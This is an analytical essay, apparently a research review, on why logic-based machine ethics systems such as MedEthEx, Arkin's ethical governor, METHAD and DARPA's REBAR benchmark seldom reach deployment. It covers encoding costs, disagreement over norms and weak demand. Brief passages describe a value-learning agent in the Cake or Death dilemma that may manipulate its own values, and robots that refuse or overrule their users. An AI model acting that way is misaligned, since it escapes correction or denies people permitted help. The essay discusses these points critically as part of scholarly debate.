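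Learning rules from cases reduces the work of writing rules. Winfield and colleagues describe a test in which a panel of five ethicists assessed GenEth's principles. Their agreement with its decisions ranged from 75% to 100% across domains. The most contested domain was whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, which was where MedEthEx had started. The ethicists' disagreement there is a separate problem from the work of encoding. Learning also doesn't remove the need to score cases or solve the perception problem.

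An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them, and reusable ontologies are meant to save developers from starting again each time. *ApplE* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025) offers one for applied ethics. It has a module for ethical theories, principles and domains, and another for the context of an event, including the agents, their intentions and the consequences of their actions. A developer can extend either module without changing the core. The team tried ApplE on a medical case and put the ontology, example queries and tutorials online.

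ApplE saves developers some of the work on vocabulary, but much less of the work on individual decisions. Under its definitions, a morally right action upholds at least one ethical principle and a morally wrong action violates at least one, but many actions do both. Accepting the refusal in the antibiotic case, for example, respects the patient's autonomy but fails to benefit him. A developer therefore needs further rules and facts to classify such an action as right, wrong or grey. These facts include the severity and duration of the consequences. Aijaz and colleagues, who don't claim that ApplE is complete, admit that these may be difficult to assign, although they find it easier to compare the available actions with each other.

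Developing ApplE also took more of an ethicist's time than the standard method recommends. That method involves the domain expert only in the initial phase, but the team brought its applied ethicist back to model the medical case. Modelling other domains may require an ethicist again. Formulas are also easy to get slightly wrong, even with expert help. One of ApplE's printed axioms is supposed to keep consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics separate, but it only rules out something that belongs to all three, so a theory could still count as both consequentialist and deontological.

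Faster solvers and better logics help with a different part of the problem. Nallur expects faster computers to fix the slowness of the early governors, but not their trouble with contradictions. Dennis lists work on defeasible logic, in which rules can have exceptions, as a way to simplify ethical rules. The research is still active. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites a new logic by Priya and Rao for verifying properties such as fairness, and a method by Ghosh and Smith that checks obligations and prohibitions as the environment changes. Ghosh and Smith use an unmanned aircraft as their case study, as does the work on ETHAN.

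### What the cost explanation predicts

If the effort of encoding is the main obstacle, use should rise as encoding gets easier. Some of it has become easier since MedEthEx, because researchers have released HERA's code and the model-checking framework behind ETHAN, and GenEth lets ethicists find a principle by entering cases. None of this has led to a care robot or a clinical adviser in routine use, as far as the published record shows.

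These tools weaken the explanation only a little, because they mainly reduce the work of writing and checking rules. They help less with background facts and hardly at all with perception. In 2023, Dennis still listed as open questions whether knowledge engineering is practical and how a machine gets the information it needs to start reasoning ethically.

The explanation also predicts that advisory programs should come into use before robots, since people type in the facts and the program has time to calculate. METHAD had both advantages and still stopped at the proof of concept. Its shortage of training cases was an encoding problem, but the open question of legal responsibility and the lack of a product plan were not.

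Whether encoding costs too much also depends on what the buyer gains. Businesses and hospitals have paid experts to write rules for other kinds of software, so cost can't explain why logic-based ethical AI is rarely used unless ethical rules cost more than those did or bring in less. Language models can draft formal rules from written guidelines, which may soon allow a better test. If drafting becomes nearly free and hospitals still don't use advisory programs that need no sensors, the labour of writing rules was probably not the obstacle.

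## The view that there is no agreed ethics to encode

Some people think the real obstacle is deciding which norms to encode, a problem that would remain even if encoding them took little work. A hospital or an army needs a specification before it can use a system, that is, a statement of what the system should do that testers can check it against. An ethical reasoner's specification has to contain norms that the people responsible for the system accept. But philosophers defend rival theories and experts disagree about cases, so there may be no suitable norms to specify.

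Many researchers in the field accept at least part of this view. Nallur found no consensus on which ethical theory suits any particular domain, let alone machines in general. Dennis and Fisher ask how anyone could formalise the general properties of an ethical reasoner without being able to define its correct output for a specific input. But disagreement among philosophers stops a project only if it extends to the situations the system will have to handle, and only if nobody has the authority to decide what the system should do in them.

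### Rival theories

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) illustrates the disagreement with two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy person off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

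| Who judges | Pull the switch? | Push the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarians who simply compare the number of deaths | yes | yes |
| Kantians, who forbid using a person merely as a means | disputed | no |
| Most people in surveys | yes | no |

No single program can agree with every row. Trolley problems are rare, but the same theories also disagree about medical decisions. In MedEthEx's antibiotic case, weighing the consequences favours trying to change the patient's mind, while respect for his choice favours accepting it.

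Philosophers also disagree about whether there are any moral facts for a program to get right. In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, as reproduced by Econlib (2009), just over half of 3,226 respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are such facts, and about 31% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. But realists and anti-realists can agree that a care robot shouldn't lie about a patient's medication, and a specification needs only that verdict, so the disagreement matters less for engineering than it seems to.

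### Whether any list of rules could be enough

Particularists deny that right action follows from general principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues that a fact that favours an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but Dancy holds that this reason disappears if the lender stole the book from a library.

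This differs from Ross's view, on which a duty keeps its weight even when another duty overrides it. MedEthEx depends on Ross being right. All its learned conditions have the form "at least", so a higher score for benefit can never make an action less acceptable. A particularist would deny this. A patient's pleasure usually favours an activity, for instance, but not if the pleasure comes from humiliating a carer. A programmer could write

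`favours ← pleasure, not cruel`

and a particularist would reply that the list of exceptions has no end. John McDowell made a related claim about virtue, that no code can capture what a virtuous person knows. However carefully somebody drafts the code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong.

Particularism is a serious objection to a general-purpose moral machine but a weaker one to a device with a few possible actions. The eldercare robot acts the same way whenever its ten yes-or-no perceptions are the same, and a particularist would expect some of those situations to call for different actions. But particularism doesn't predict how often this will happen, and a care home might tolerate rare mistakes that a nurse can correct. Graff (2024) similarly concludes in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* that artificial agents are unlikely to have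 full moral competence but may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity to the details of a case matters less.

Miles Brundage's *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) combines this kind of objection, about the nature of ethics, with two others, about the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. It argues that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but can't guarantee it, and that even a technical solution would not be enough to ensure good results for society. This is a good argument against anyone who promises a guarantee. However, hospitals employ doctors and nurses without one, so a system that behaved well often enough might still be worth buying. A buyer would want an estimate of how often it behaves well, but testers can't produce one without knowing which answers are right.

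Another objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the rules. According to *Why machines cannot be moral*, the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it, so a machine could offer only a shallow imitation. This could be a reason for a grieving family to ignore METHAD's advice, but it has little bearing on whether a robot should remind someone to take a pill.

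### Dilemmas in place of right answers

Researchers who have no set of correct answers to check against often test their programs on dilemmas. Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues argue in *Cake, death, and trolleys* that some dilemmas can serve as benchmarks. Nallur finds that simulated dilemmas are the most popular way to evaluate ethical machines. The trolley problem is the most common choice, but the other dilemmas in Nallur's list test different things.

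In the burning room, a robot has to decide whether to risk destroying itself to save an object that a person values. The difficulty comes from missing information rather than disagreement between ethical theories. The answer would be clear if the robot knew how much the person valued the object compared with the robot, but there is no time to ask.

In Cake or Death, an agent that is still learning its values misses the obvious right answer. The agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people, and it has time to bake one cake or kill three people. If each cake or death is worth one point on the view that favours it, baking has an expected value of 0.5 and killing has one of 1.5, so the agent kills. Nallur adds that such an agent may manipulate its own values to avoid hard choices.

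In the lying dilemma, a health-care robot discovers that it can get its patient to exercise by lying and making the patient feel guilty. Of the four dilemmas, a care robot's buyer would be most likely to recognise this one, and reasonable buyers could disagree about what the robot should do.

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, calls it a category mistake to validate a machine with a dilemma, because moral dilemmas have no right answer by design. Foot used the trolley to examine why people find some harmful acts permissible and others not, and her real subject was abortion. The most that such a case supports is a conditional: if someone's intuitions differ between the two versions, a certain distinction may explain why. (Cake or Death is an exception, since everyone knows the answer.)

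LaCroix's main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game that collected nearly 40 million choices about which people a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. One of its researchers said its original purpose was purely descriptive. But a month after publishing the results, he and two of his co-authors proposed a system for automating ethical decisions by aggregating such votes. A car that passed a test based on these data would agree with the average player, who may be wrong and whose opinion may change.

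A program can also pass a test on trolley problems by following a theory that its developers chose in advance. If they chose utilitarianism, and the program pulls the switch and pushes the person, they have shown that the code implements utilitarianism. This helps them find bugs, but a hospital that rejects utilitarianism learns only that the program is unsuitable for it.

LaCroix and Luccioni go further and argue that benchmarking ethics is impossible. If there are no moral facts, there is no ground truth to compare a program with, and if there are, a test set can't cover every rare situation. Neither point rules out a more modest benchmark. A hospital can measure agreement with its own written policy whether or not moral facts exist, and manufacturers test brakes even though those tests can't cover every rare situation either. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead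 of ethics, because people then have to state whose values they mean.

### Agreeing on the verdict but not on the model

Dennis and Fisher propose two kinds of check that don't require a solution to every dilemma. The first establishes that a program follows its chosen theory. For example, they verified that a robot governor based on Asimov's laws broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second. The second tests the program on scenarios whose answer people already accept. An unmanned aircraft should land on a public road only if no empty field is available, and a smart home should try to evacuate its residents whenever there is a fire.

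These scenario checks come close to what a buyer needs, but the smart home also shows how disagreement can return. In Dennis and Fisher's 2024 version, the program again rules out the evacuation because having the lights on has a small negative value. People need the lights to find their way out at night, and the principle of double effect also forbids using a bad result as a means to a good one.

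Everyone involved wanted the house to evacuate. Yet Dennis and Fisher report that the system's developers could not agree on a satisfactory way to correct the model. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence:

`power_used ← lights_on`

The negative value then belongs to `power_used`, which doesn't help anyone escape, and the principle no longer forbids the evacuation. This works, but a sceptic could object that the developers are adjusting the description until the theory gives the verdict they wanted. If so, they are relying on a verdict they had already agreed on, and the theory adds little.

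### A battlefield governor and the word "excessive"

War is a good test of the argument because states have already written down many of the rules for fighting it. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor was meant to make an autonomous weapon obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement, so its designers didn't have to choose between Kantian and utilitarian ethics.

Some of these rules suit a governor well. The program can veto an attack on a hospital that a commander has put on a list of forbidden targets, provided that it recognises the building. Proportionality, by contrast, makes an attack unlawful under the laws of war if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The governor had a separate stage for this. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* describes how, once no prohibition or unmet obligation stood in the way, the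 program looked for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that would make success most likely and collateral damage smallest.

These two aims can conflict. As an invented example, suppose that the program scores each option by its chance of destroying the target minus *w* times the expected number of civilian deaths:

| Option | Chance of success | Expected deaths | Score if w = 0.01 | Score if w = 0.05 | Score if w = 0.2 |
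|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 0.9 | 6 | **0.84** | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Small missile | 0.8 | 2 | 0.78 | **0.70** | 0.40 |
| Wait until the target leaves town | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

The program would choose a different option under each weight, and no treaty specifies which weight to use. Even with an agreed weight, the best-scoring attack might be unlawful. Two expected deaths could be excessive for a supply truck but not for a rocket launcher about to fire on a city. The program would also need a value for each target and a cut-off for "excessive", both of which military lawyers and commanders decide by judgement.

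Nallur concludes that no known ethical governor could infer whether a response is proportional. He adds that Arkin's architecture does not specify how to evaluate whether an act is permissible, and that there were no experiments on how well robots chose between several actions in difficult situations. Written law therefore removes part of the disagreement, but a person still has to decide how some of its terms apply.

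### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical readiness

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has since approached the problem through testing. Its Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to carry it out. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach. DARPA's programme page of the same name describes plans for a common language for testers and for simulated scenarios of increasing ethical difficulty. The standard is a set of "military operational values", so DARPA chose whose values to measure without requiring philosophers to agree first.

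*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a DARPA-funded benchmark that probably came out of this work, since its developers include staff of Kitware, which ExecutiveGov (2024) lists among the seven contractors. The benchmark breaks down five principles recommended for the US Department of Defense, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, into 135 things that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detects a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which the vehicle is visible.

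Each of these tests has an "ethical difficulty" from 0 to 100. For detecting vehicles, the rating depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, and is set by the easiest of these conditions. A flight in moderate fog and very light rain gets the low rating for the rain, so a drone gets credit for a difficult test only when all the conditions are difficult.

A buyer who looked only at the scores could prefer a drone that performed worse. In the team's worked example, a drone that passes all three tests scores 30 with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest test, its score rises to 50 because failed tests drop out of the calculation, while confidence falls to about 67%.

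Diller and colleagues tested REBAR on a simulated drone that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations. The drone recognised objects well and usually completed its mission, but it was poor at refraining from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in easy configurations. The team concludes that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

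An army could act on that result without settling any question in moral philosophy, because the test replaces a contested judgement with a definite one. A simulator can check that a target near bystanders was not marked, but proportionality is not among the five attributes the team reports. The published difficulty table for vehicles also measures how hard it is to see, not how hard it is to decide whether to attack. A rocket launcher beside a school on a clear day would be easy to detect, but deciding whether to attack it would be very hard. Users can change the tables and thresholds, but then somebody with authority has to choose them.

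### What a buyer could approve

The most natural reply to the argument is that people agree about most everyday cases. LaCroix and Luccioni concede that different theories often recommend the same action for different reasons. A buyer could therefore approve a list of agreed verdicts and require the system to pass every other case to a person. This seems workable, but the agreed verdicts don't determine the verdict in a new case, and the system has to detect when a case falls outside the list. Ethicists may all accept that a fully autonomous refusal should stand, and still disagree about whether a frightened patient's refusal is fully autonomous.

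Professional codes offer a different kind of agreement. Their wording is often as open as that of the laws of war. A duty to act in a patient's best interests, for example, leaves most of the decision to the nurse. METHAD's developers started from the best-known ethical principles in medicine but left out justice because there was no agreed theory of it. But a profession, unlike a philosophical theory, has committees that can interpret its code and answer for their interpretation. A hospital could approve a system that encoded such a committee's specific rulings, but it would have less reason to trust a programmer's interpretation of the professional code.

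Developers can also make a system configurable and let the buyer choose. HERA and Juno, its reimplementation by Dennis and her colleagues, both support several ethical theories. A hospital's board, which has the authority to settle the disagreement, would then do so instead of the developers. But the board would have to understand what it was choosing, which is difficult even for experts. The smart home's expert developers missed the effect of a single small value. More options also require more testing. The rule-bending care robot has three priorities, each set from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible settings. Some buyers would also choose badly. LaCroix and Luccioni suggest that customers may prefer a car that always protects its passengers, whatever happens to pedestrians.

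Dennis and Fisher suggest a partial safeguard for systems that learn their users' values. The system could recheck itself against standard scenarios and raise an alarm when a user's preferences conflict with ordinary ethics. A buyer could approve those scenarios more easily than an ethical theory, but someone would have to write them.

The most ambitious reply is to build the disagreement into the program. Nallur describes a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill for decisions under moral uncertainty, in which each theory counts according to how much credence (degree of belief) the user has in it. One way to do this is a weighted vote. Suppose a patient has refused a pill and the robot has three options. The user gives 60% credence to a view centred on autonomy and 40% to one centred on welfare. Each view awards 2 points to its favourite option, 1 to the next and 0 to the last:

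| View | Stay quiet | Remind again | Call a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (60%) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Welfare (40%) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted total | 1.2 | **1.4** | 0.4 |

The robot reminds the patient again, although silence ranks first on the view with more credence. This compromise is sensible but fragile. The robot would stay quiet if the user's credence in the autonomy view rose above two thirds. It would also stay quiet if a programmer added a fourth option, "stay quiet and log the refusal", that ranked just below staying quiet on both views. First place would then be worth 3 points, and silence would get 2.2 to reminding's 1.8, even though nobody's moral beliefs had changed.

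A care home's manager would therefore have to sign a document that assigns 60% credence to autonomy, and explain to a family why the figure wasn't 70%. Moral uncertainty may be the right attitude for a philosopher, but using it as a specification means having to settle several disputed numbers instead of one disputed choice.

### Where working systems should be found

If the lack of agreed norms is the main obstacle, symbolic systems should be in routine use only where a legislature, regulator or employer has already settled the rule precisely enough that the facts decide each case. Arkin's governor had rules backed by an authority, but they did not define proportionality precisely enough. A widely used product whose makers had settled a contested moral question themselves would count against this explanation.

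The lack of an agreed ethics can't explain every case of disuse. An agreed rule may be necessary for a program to be used, but it isn't sufficient. MedEthEx's rule upholds a right to refuse treatment that the law already gives competent patients, yet the program remained a prototype.

Some systems can also probably be deployed without agreed norms. Delphi's developers let the public put moral questions to it without such agreement, and people complained about the answers only after seeing them. With a symbolic system, objections can start earlier. Anyone who reads `waived ← refused, not harm` can see that the robot will override some refusals, and a relative, lawyer or nurse can dispute the rule before the care home buys the robot. Disagreement may therefore hold back written rules more than learned systems, because written rules show buyers what they would be approving.

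## The view that nobody needed it

On this view, symbolic ethical AI stayed in the laboratory because hospitals, care homes and robot makers had no problem that it solved better than a safety limit or a colleague. A care home, for example, could approve every rule in a robot's program and still have no use for a robot that reasons from those rules.

Much of the argument comes from a dispute about whether anyone should build robots that reason about moral questions without real-time human input. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examine the reasons for building them, find all of them inadequate, and call for a moratorium on commercial robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight researchers and commentators, including the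 Andersons and Alan Winfield, reply in turn. Formosa and Ryan also defend building such robots in *Making Moral Machines*. Whether people should build a machine is a different question from whether anyone would pay for it, but the disputed reasons are also the selling points a manufacturer would have had.

### Whether robots need moral reasoning

One argument for building these machines is that they are inevitable. Robots will work in hospitals and other places where their actions matter morally, the argument goes, so they will need to reason morally. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree that robots will work in such places but deny that they will therefore need moral reasoning, because a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog can help or hurt the residents of a care home, but its trainers only make it safe and reliable. An AI system called Corti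 listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack, but the operator decides what to do. If any potential for harm were enough to require moral reasoning, even an internet-connected kettle would need it, since it could leak personal data.

The eight respondents disagree with each other about this. The Andersons say the need for machine ethics is inevitable, because people are already developing machines that act on their own in ethically significant ways. Fabio Fossa argues that if a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole task hands that judgement to the machine too. A machine that stopped and waited for a human whenever a moral question came up would lose much of its appeal. In his view, Corti is not a counterexample, because it automates only part of the operator's job.

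Two of the respondents concede more. Alejandro Rosas thinks that current healthcare robots don't need moral reasoning, because their programmers can work out the right response to each set of facts in advance. He expects the need to arise only when AI can learn about any domain and robots move around freely. Winfield agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicit ethical agents aren't inevitable, but in 2019 he thought a moratorium was premature because commercial development had not started. Both men defend research on these machines, so their doubts about any present use carry some weight.

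The next reason given for building moral reasoning into robots is that it would stop them from harming people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers already prevent harm by adding safety features or limiting where people use a machine. Lift doors have sensors, lawn mowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. If the aim is safety, they say, developers should call the result a safe robot.

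Formosa and Ryan consider this a false choice. They agree that a toaster only has to be safe, but think that safety may not be enough if

- doing nothing would allow harm, as when somebody falls into a river;
- the machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would with scarce medicine; or
- safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medication.

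Even then, a machine needs moral reasoning only if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. These conditions amount to a description of the potential market, and few of the machines discussed so far clearly meet them:

| Machine | Does safety leave a moral choice open? | Is there time to ask a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Lift door | no | no |
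| METHAD | yes | yes, a clinician decides anyway |
| EthEl | yes | usually, since harm builds up over hours |
| Robotic triage nurse | yes | sometimes |
| Self-driving car about to crash | yes | no |

Formosa and Ryan use EthEl as an example of a machine that needs moral reasoning, but a simpler robot could phone a nurse when a patient misses a dose. EthEl would be more useful in a home where one nurse looks after forty residents at night and can't answer every call.

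The self-driving car is the case in which a machine most needs to decide alone, but it may also be one in which regulators want a fixed rule. Formosa and Ryan think developers could probably already build a crude version that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. But Rosas argues that the law should settle such dilemmas and that manufacturers should most likely build compliance into the car, which would then need no moral principles of its own.

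Adam Poulsen offers a more modest example, a powered wheelchair that always stops before it hits somebody. Within that limit, it could let an impatient user take over the steering and speed, because independence matters to that user. He also cites his own study with 102 participants, which found that a care robot that adapts to its user's values is acceptable and usable. The study is some evidence of interest, but people may accept a feature without being willing to pay for it. A manufacturer could also offer much the same independence with a manual switch.

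### Trust, misuse and better judgement

Some machine ethicists argue that complex robots will need moral competence because programmers can't predict everything the robots will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people can restrict the setting instead. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, couldn't predict its next move, but this was harmless because it could only play Go. Restricting the setting works for a robot that carries linen along one hospital corridor, but it works less well for a home robot, which is useful partly because it can do many things.

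Another possible reason to give robots moral reasoning is that it might increase public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what the public would be trusting. If it is the algorithm, developers should make it transparent. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct. If it is the development process, it needs standards and certificates, which hospitals already know how to request from suppliers. None of these measures requires the robot to reason about ethics.

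A moral robot could also refuse to take part in wrongdoing, but a refusal can do harm. A car that won't start after its driver has been drinking could trap a woman trying to escape a violent partner. It is also unclear whether a robot should bring an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. Few people would pay for a robot that overrules them, though they might pay for one that overrules somebody else. A haulage company, for example, has good reasons to fit alcohol locks to its lorries.

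The most ambitious claim is that machines could become better moral reasoners than people, since they don't get tired or take sides. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that "better" assumes a known standard of moral truth, and that people who hand over their moral decisions could lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan take the loss of skill seriously, especially in care work, but see it as a reason to limit which decisions people hand over. The claim is also too vague to help a buyer. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* asks supporters how they would achieve the social equality and improved morality they promise.

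The last reason given for building moral machines is that doing so would teach us about human morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this because emotions, circumstances and evolution shape people's moral judgements, so a program based on an ethical theory would reveal little about them. Winfield, however, is mainly interested in this kind of knowledge. He wants to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour, which he can study in a laboratory without customers, and he is sceptical about using such machines in the real world.

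### Clinical ethics as a "non-problem"

A similar dispute followed the publication of METHAD. Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou (2022) titled their commentary *Algorithmic Ethics: A Technically Sweet Solution to a Non-Problem*. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer used "technically sweet" for a solution so attractive that people pursue it first and ask what to do about it later. In the commentary, they object that METHAD's developers never explained why an AI tool is the right way to help with ethical decisions, which leaves its possible benefits and harms unclear.

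"Non-problem" seems too strong. The 2023 systematic review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* cites studies in which doctors often face ethical difficulties, for example when a patient can't decide or the family disagrees. Doctors and nurses who feel unable to handle these decisions report more stress, which can lead to burnout and occasionally to resignation. Many hospitals have ethics consultants or committees, but coverage varies between countries. So clinicians do need help, and the criticism applies better to the claim that software should provide it.

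Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe a setting where that claim is easier to defend. Committees that control access to genetic data have to check whether each proposed study fits what the participants consented to. These committees can be slow, and they may interpret the same wording differently. The Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) turns consent terms and requests into standard, machine-readable categories. Applicants get the same review for the same inputs, can often predict a refusal, and have clearer grounds for an appeal. People still make the decisions, although Rahimzadeh and colleagues expect later versions to let committees automate some of them.

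These committees handle many similar requests under terms that are already written down. METHAD would advise on unusual cases, which a hospital may see only occasionally and would probably want to discuss anyway. Software has more to offer the data committees, even though bedside decisions are more serious.

### The reasons for and against in the review

The reviewers searched four databases in September 2022 and analysed 24 articles and 20 commentaries. Of these 44 publications, 42 had first authors who worked in the United States or Europe. The table summarises the most prominent reasons for and against using AI in clinical ethical decisions.

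| Principle | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | predicts what incapacitated patients want, which relatives often get wrong | reduces patients to statistics about similar people, and preferences change |
| Beneficence | gives reliable information, reaches small hospitals and may save money | can be wrong in individual cases and lacks empathy and context |
| Non-maleficence | relieves relatives who have to decide | adds stress if it contradicts them, and staff may lose ethical skills |
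| Justice | makes assessments less biased | repeats bias in its data, and hospitals could adjust it to suit their budgets |
| Explicability | none prominent | is hard to understand and to hold anyone accountable for |

These reasons all concerned just five tools, and only METHAD had been built. Three of the other four would predict a patient's wishes, one of them specifically about resuscitation. The fourth would assess surgical risks to reduce bias in choosing patients. None of these four proposals centres on written ethical norms, so the review is better evidence about demand for predictions than about demand for rules.

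It also reveals little about what hospitals want. Nearly all the publications present scholars' arguments, and the reviewers found almost no discussion of how people would work with the tools. They also point out that ethicists still disagree about how to measure the quality of human ethics consultation, which makes it hard to show that software improves on it. So a hospital that badly needs help could still have no evidence to justify buying the software.

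### METAP, an ethics tool without software

Some of the obstacles have nothing to do with computers. Meyer-Zehnder, Albisser Schleger and colleagues (2017), in *How to introduce medical ethics at the bedside*, studied METAP, a method that consists of a manual, a short leaflet with checklists, and training. It has four levels:

1. A staff member with an ethical concern consults the leaflet.
2. If that isn't enough, they ask a colleague with training in the method.
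3. For a more complex problem, the ward team holds a structured case discussion.
4. The team calls in an ethics consultant, if the hospital has one.

Three intensive care units and two geriatric wards in four Swiss hospitals introduced METAP. The researchers collected 122 questionnaires and interviewed 63 people, alone or in groups. They then counted the comments about what had helped or hindered its use. The most frequent topics included these:

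| Factor | Comments that it helped | Comments that it hindered |
|---|---|---|
| The clinical situation, such as a disagreement about treatment | 24 | 10 |
| An existing or developing ethics culture | 17 | 0 |
| A felt need for such a method | 14 | 0 |
| Committed staff | 14 | 1 |
| Time | 10 | 34 |
| Cooperation between professions | 5 | 11 |
| Number and turnover of staff | 0 | 15 |

Lack of time was by far the most common complaint. Yet staff who filled in the questionnaire gave the available time, staff, rooms and management support an average rating of 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 4. When interviewers asked directly whether the ward had enough staff to deal with an ethical problem, nobody gave a clear no. One nurse called lack of time "a bad excuse". Meyer-Zehnder and colleagues conclude that people can overcome these shortages once they are convinced the benefits justify the effort.

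This supports the idea that demand matters more than resources. All 14 comments about a felt need came from the two pilot wards, which also gave the highest average ratings (3.1 and 3.2, compared with 2.6 on the lowest-rated ward). But the pilot wards had used METAP for two and a half years and the others for seven to seventeen months, so familiarity could explain the difference. The interviews also left out people who had rejected the method early on, because interviewees needed to have taken part in at least two case discussions.

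METAP needed no sensors or formal rules, but shift work, staff turnover and other new projects still hindered its use, and people forgot about it if they didn't use it regularly. A digital adviser would probably meet the same obstacles. But wards did use METAP, which suggests that clinicians want some ethical help. Staff tended to use it when they disagreed about a treatment or the doctor didn't know what to do. METHAD's score between 0 and 1 can't replace a meeting where the people who will carry out a decision can argue about it first. Software might still help with urgent cases, since staff found it hard to arrange a discussion at short notice and expected outside consultants to take too long.

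### Who answers for the advice

A hospital also has to know who is responsible if its staff follow bad advice. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins write that the human operator keeps all the responsibility when using Corti. A clinician who followed METHAD would presumably keep it too. For machines that act on their own decisions, the Andersons want to hold the designers and builders responsible.

Formosa and Ryan discuss the worry that nobody will be fully responsible for such machines, because their makers and owners don't control each decision. They point out that dog owners don't fully control their dogs either, but the law can still hold them responsible for what the dogs do. Legislators could likewise make manufacturers or owners liable, or require every user to pay into an insurance scheme. This would compensate victims, although some people would still want a particular person punished.

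The question of who is responsible for the program's advice seems solvable, but every solution makes the product less attractive to somebody. If clinicians keep all the responsibility, they still have to think each case through, so the program saves them little work. If the maker accepts responsibility, it has to charge enough to cover the risk. A doctor who rejects the advice may also be in trouble if the patient dies, since the family's lawyer could point to the recorded recommendation. A hospital can avoid these problems by continuing to ask its ethics committee.

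Regulation could add to the cost. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for medical purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. METHAD's recommendations for or against treating a patient might qualify, though its makers could argue that they assess only the ethics of the treatment. If it counted as a medical device, they would need clinical evidence that it works, which is hard to get without an accepted measure of good ethical advice. The EU's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems are being phased in, could also require risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. Written rules would make some of the documentation easier. A version for teaching medical students might avoid many of these duties but would be a much smaller product.

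Robot makers have a similar reason for caution. Winfield thinks explicitly ethical machines should go through public consultation before use and face stricter regulation than ordinary robots. If regulators agreed with him, a manufacturer that could get the same behaviour from a fixed safety limit would have a good reason to use the limit instead.

### What researchers gain from a new formalism

Researchers might have finished more of these systems even without buyers if their own field had rewarded them for it. Tolmeijer and colleagues analyse machine ethics using the sociologist Richard Whitley's scheme, which compares sciences by how uncertain their tasks are and how much their researchers depend on each other.

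| Dimension | Question | Rating for machine ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Technical task uncertainty | How much do methods and interpretations of results vary? | high |
| Strategic task uncertainty | How much do researchers disagree about which problems matter? | high |
| Strategic dependence | How much do they rely on peers for validation and reputation? | high |
| Functional dependence | How much do they need each other's results and resources? | medium |

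The last rating is only medium because anyone with a computer can contribute, although researchers still build on each other's results. Tolmeijer and colleagues use Whitley's term "polycentric oligarchy" to describe the field. Separate clusters of researchers confirm their own assumptions and communicate little with one another. One cluster studies norms in systems with many agents, another translates ethical theories into logic, and a third uses machine learning. The clusters share no benchmarks or standard tasks.

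This could favour new formalisms over maintained systems. A specialist in logic can judge a new logic from a paper, but not whether a robot is still helping the night staff after three years. Without a benchmark, a team also can't easily show that an old system has improved since last year. A new formalism needs no expensive equipment and can be published as soon as the proofs are done, while maintenance takes years and produces few papers.

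There is little evidence for this explanation. The claim that academic rewards favour new formalisms is inferred from Tolmeijer and colleagues' description, and they don't make it themselves. They identify the clusters "at first glance" and rate the field by their own judgement, without analysing citations, grants or careers. Most of computer science also rewards publications, yet companies in other areas sometimes turn academic prototypes into products. Academic rewards might therefore explain why researchers stopped at a prototype, but not why no company continued the work.

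Researchers' stated aims are more direct evidence. Winfield, like METHAD's developers, was not trying to make a product, so at least some of the prototypes were finished experiments. The Andersons, by contrast, say they are "developing and deploying" principles for autonomous systems.

### Better technology without buyers

If lack of demand is the main obstacle, better technology alone will not bring symbolic ethical AI into use. Better speech recognition and free, ready-made rules would improve EthEl, but a care home satisfied with a pill dispenser and a nurse still wouldn't buy it. The demand explanation predicts that symbolic ethical AI will be used where an organisation makes the same kind of decision many times, has to justify each one and can't afford to have a person work through them all.

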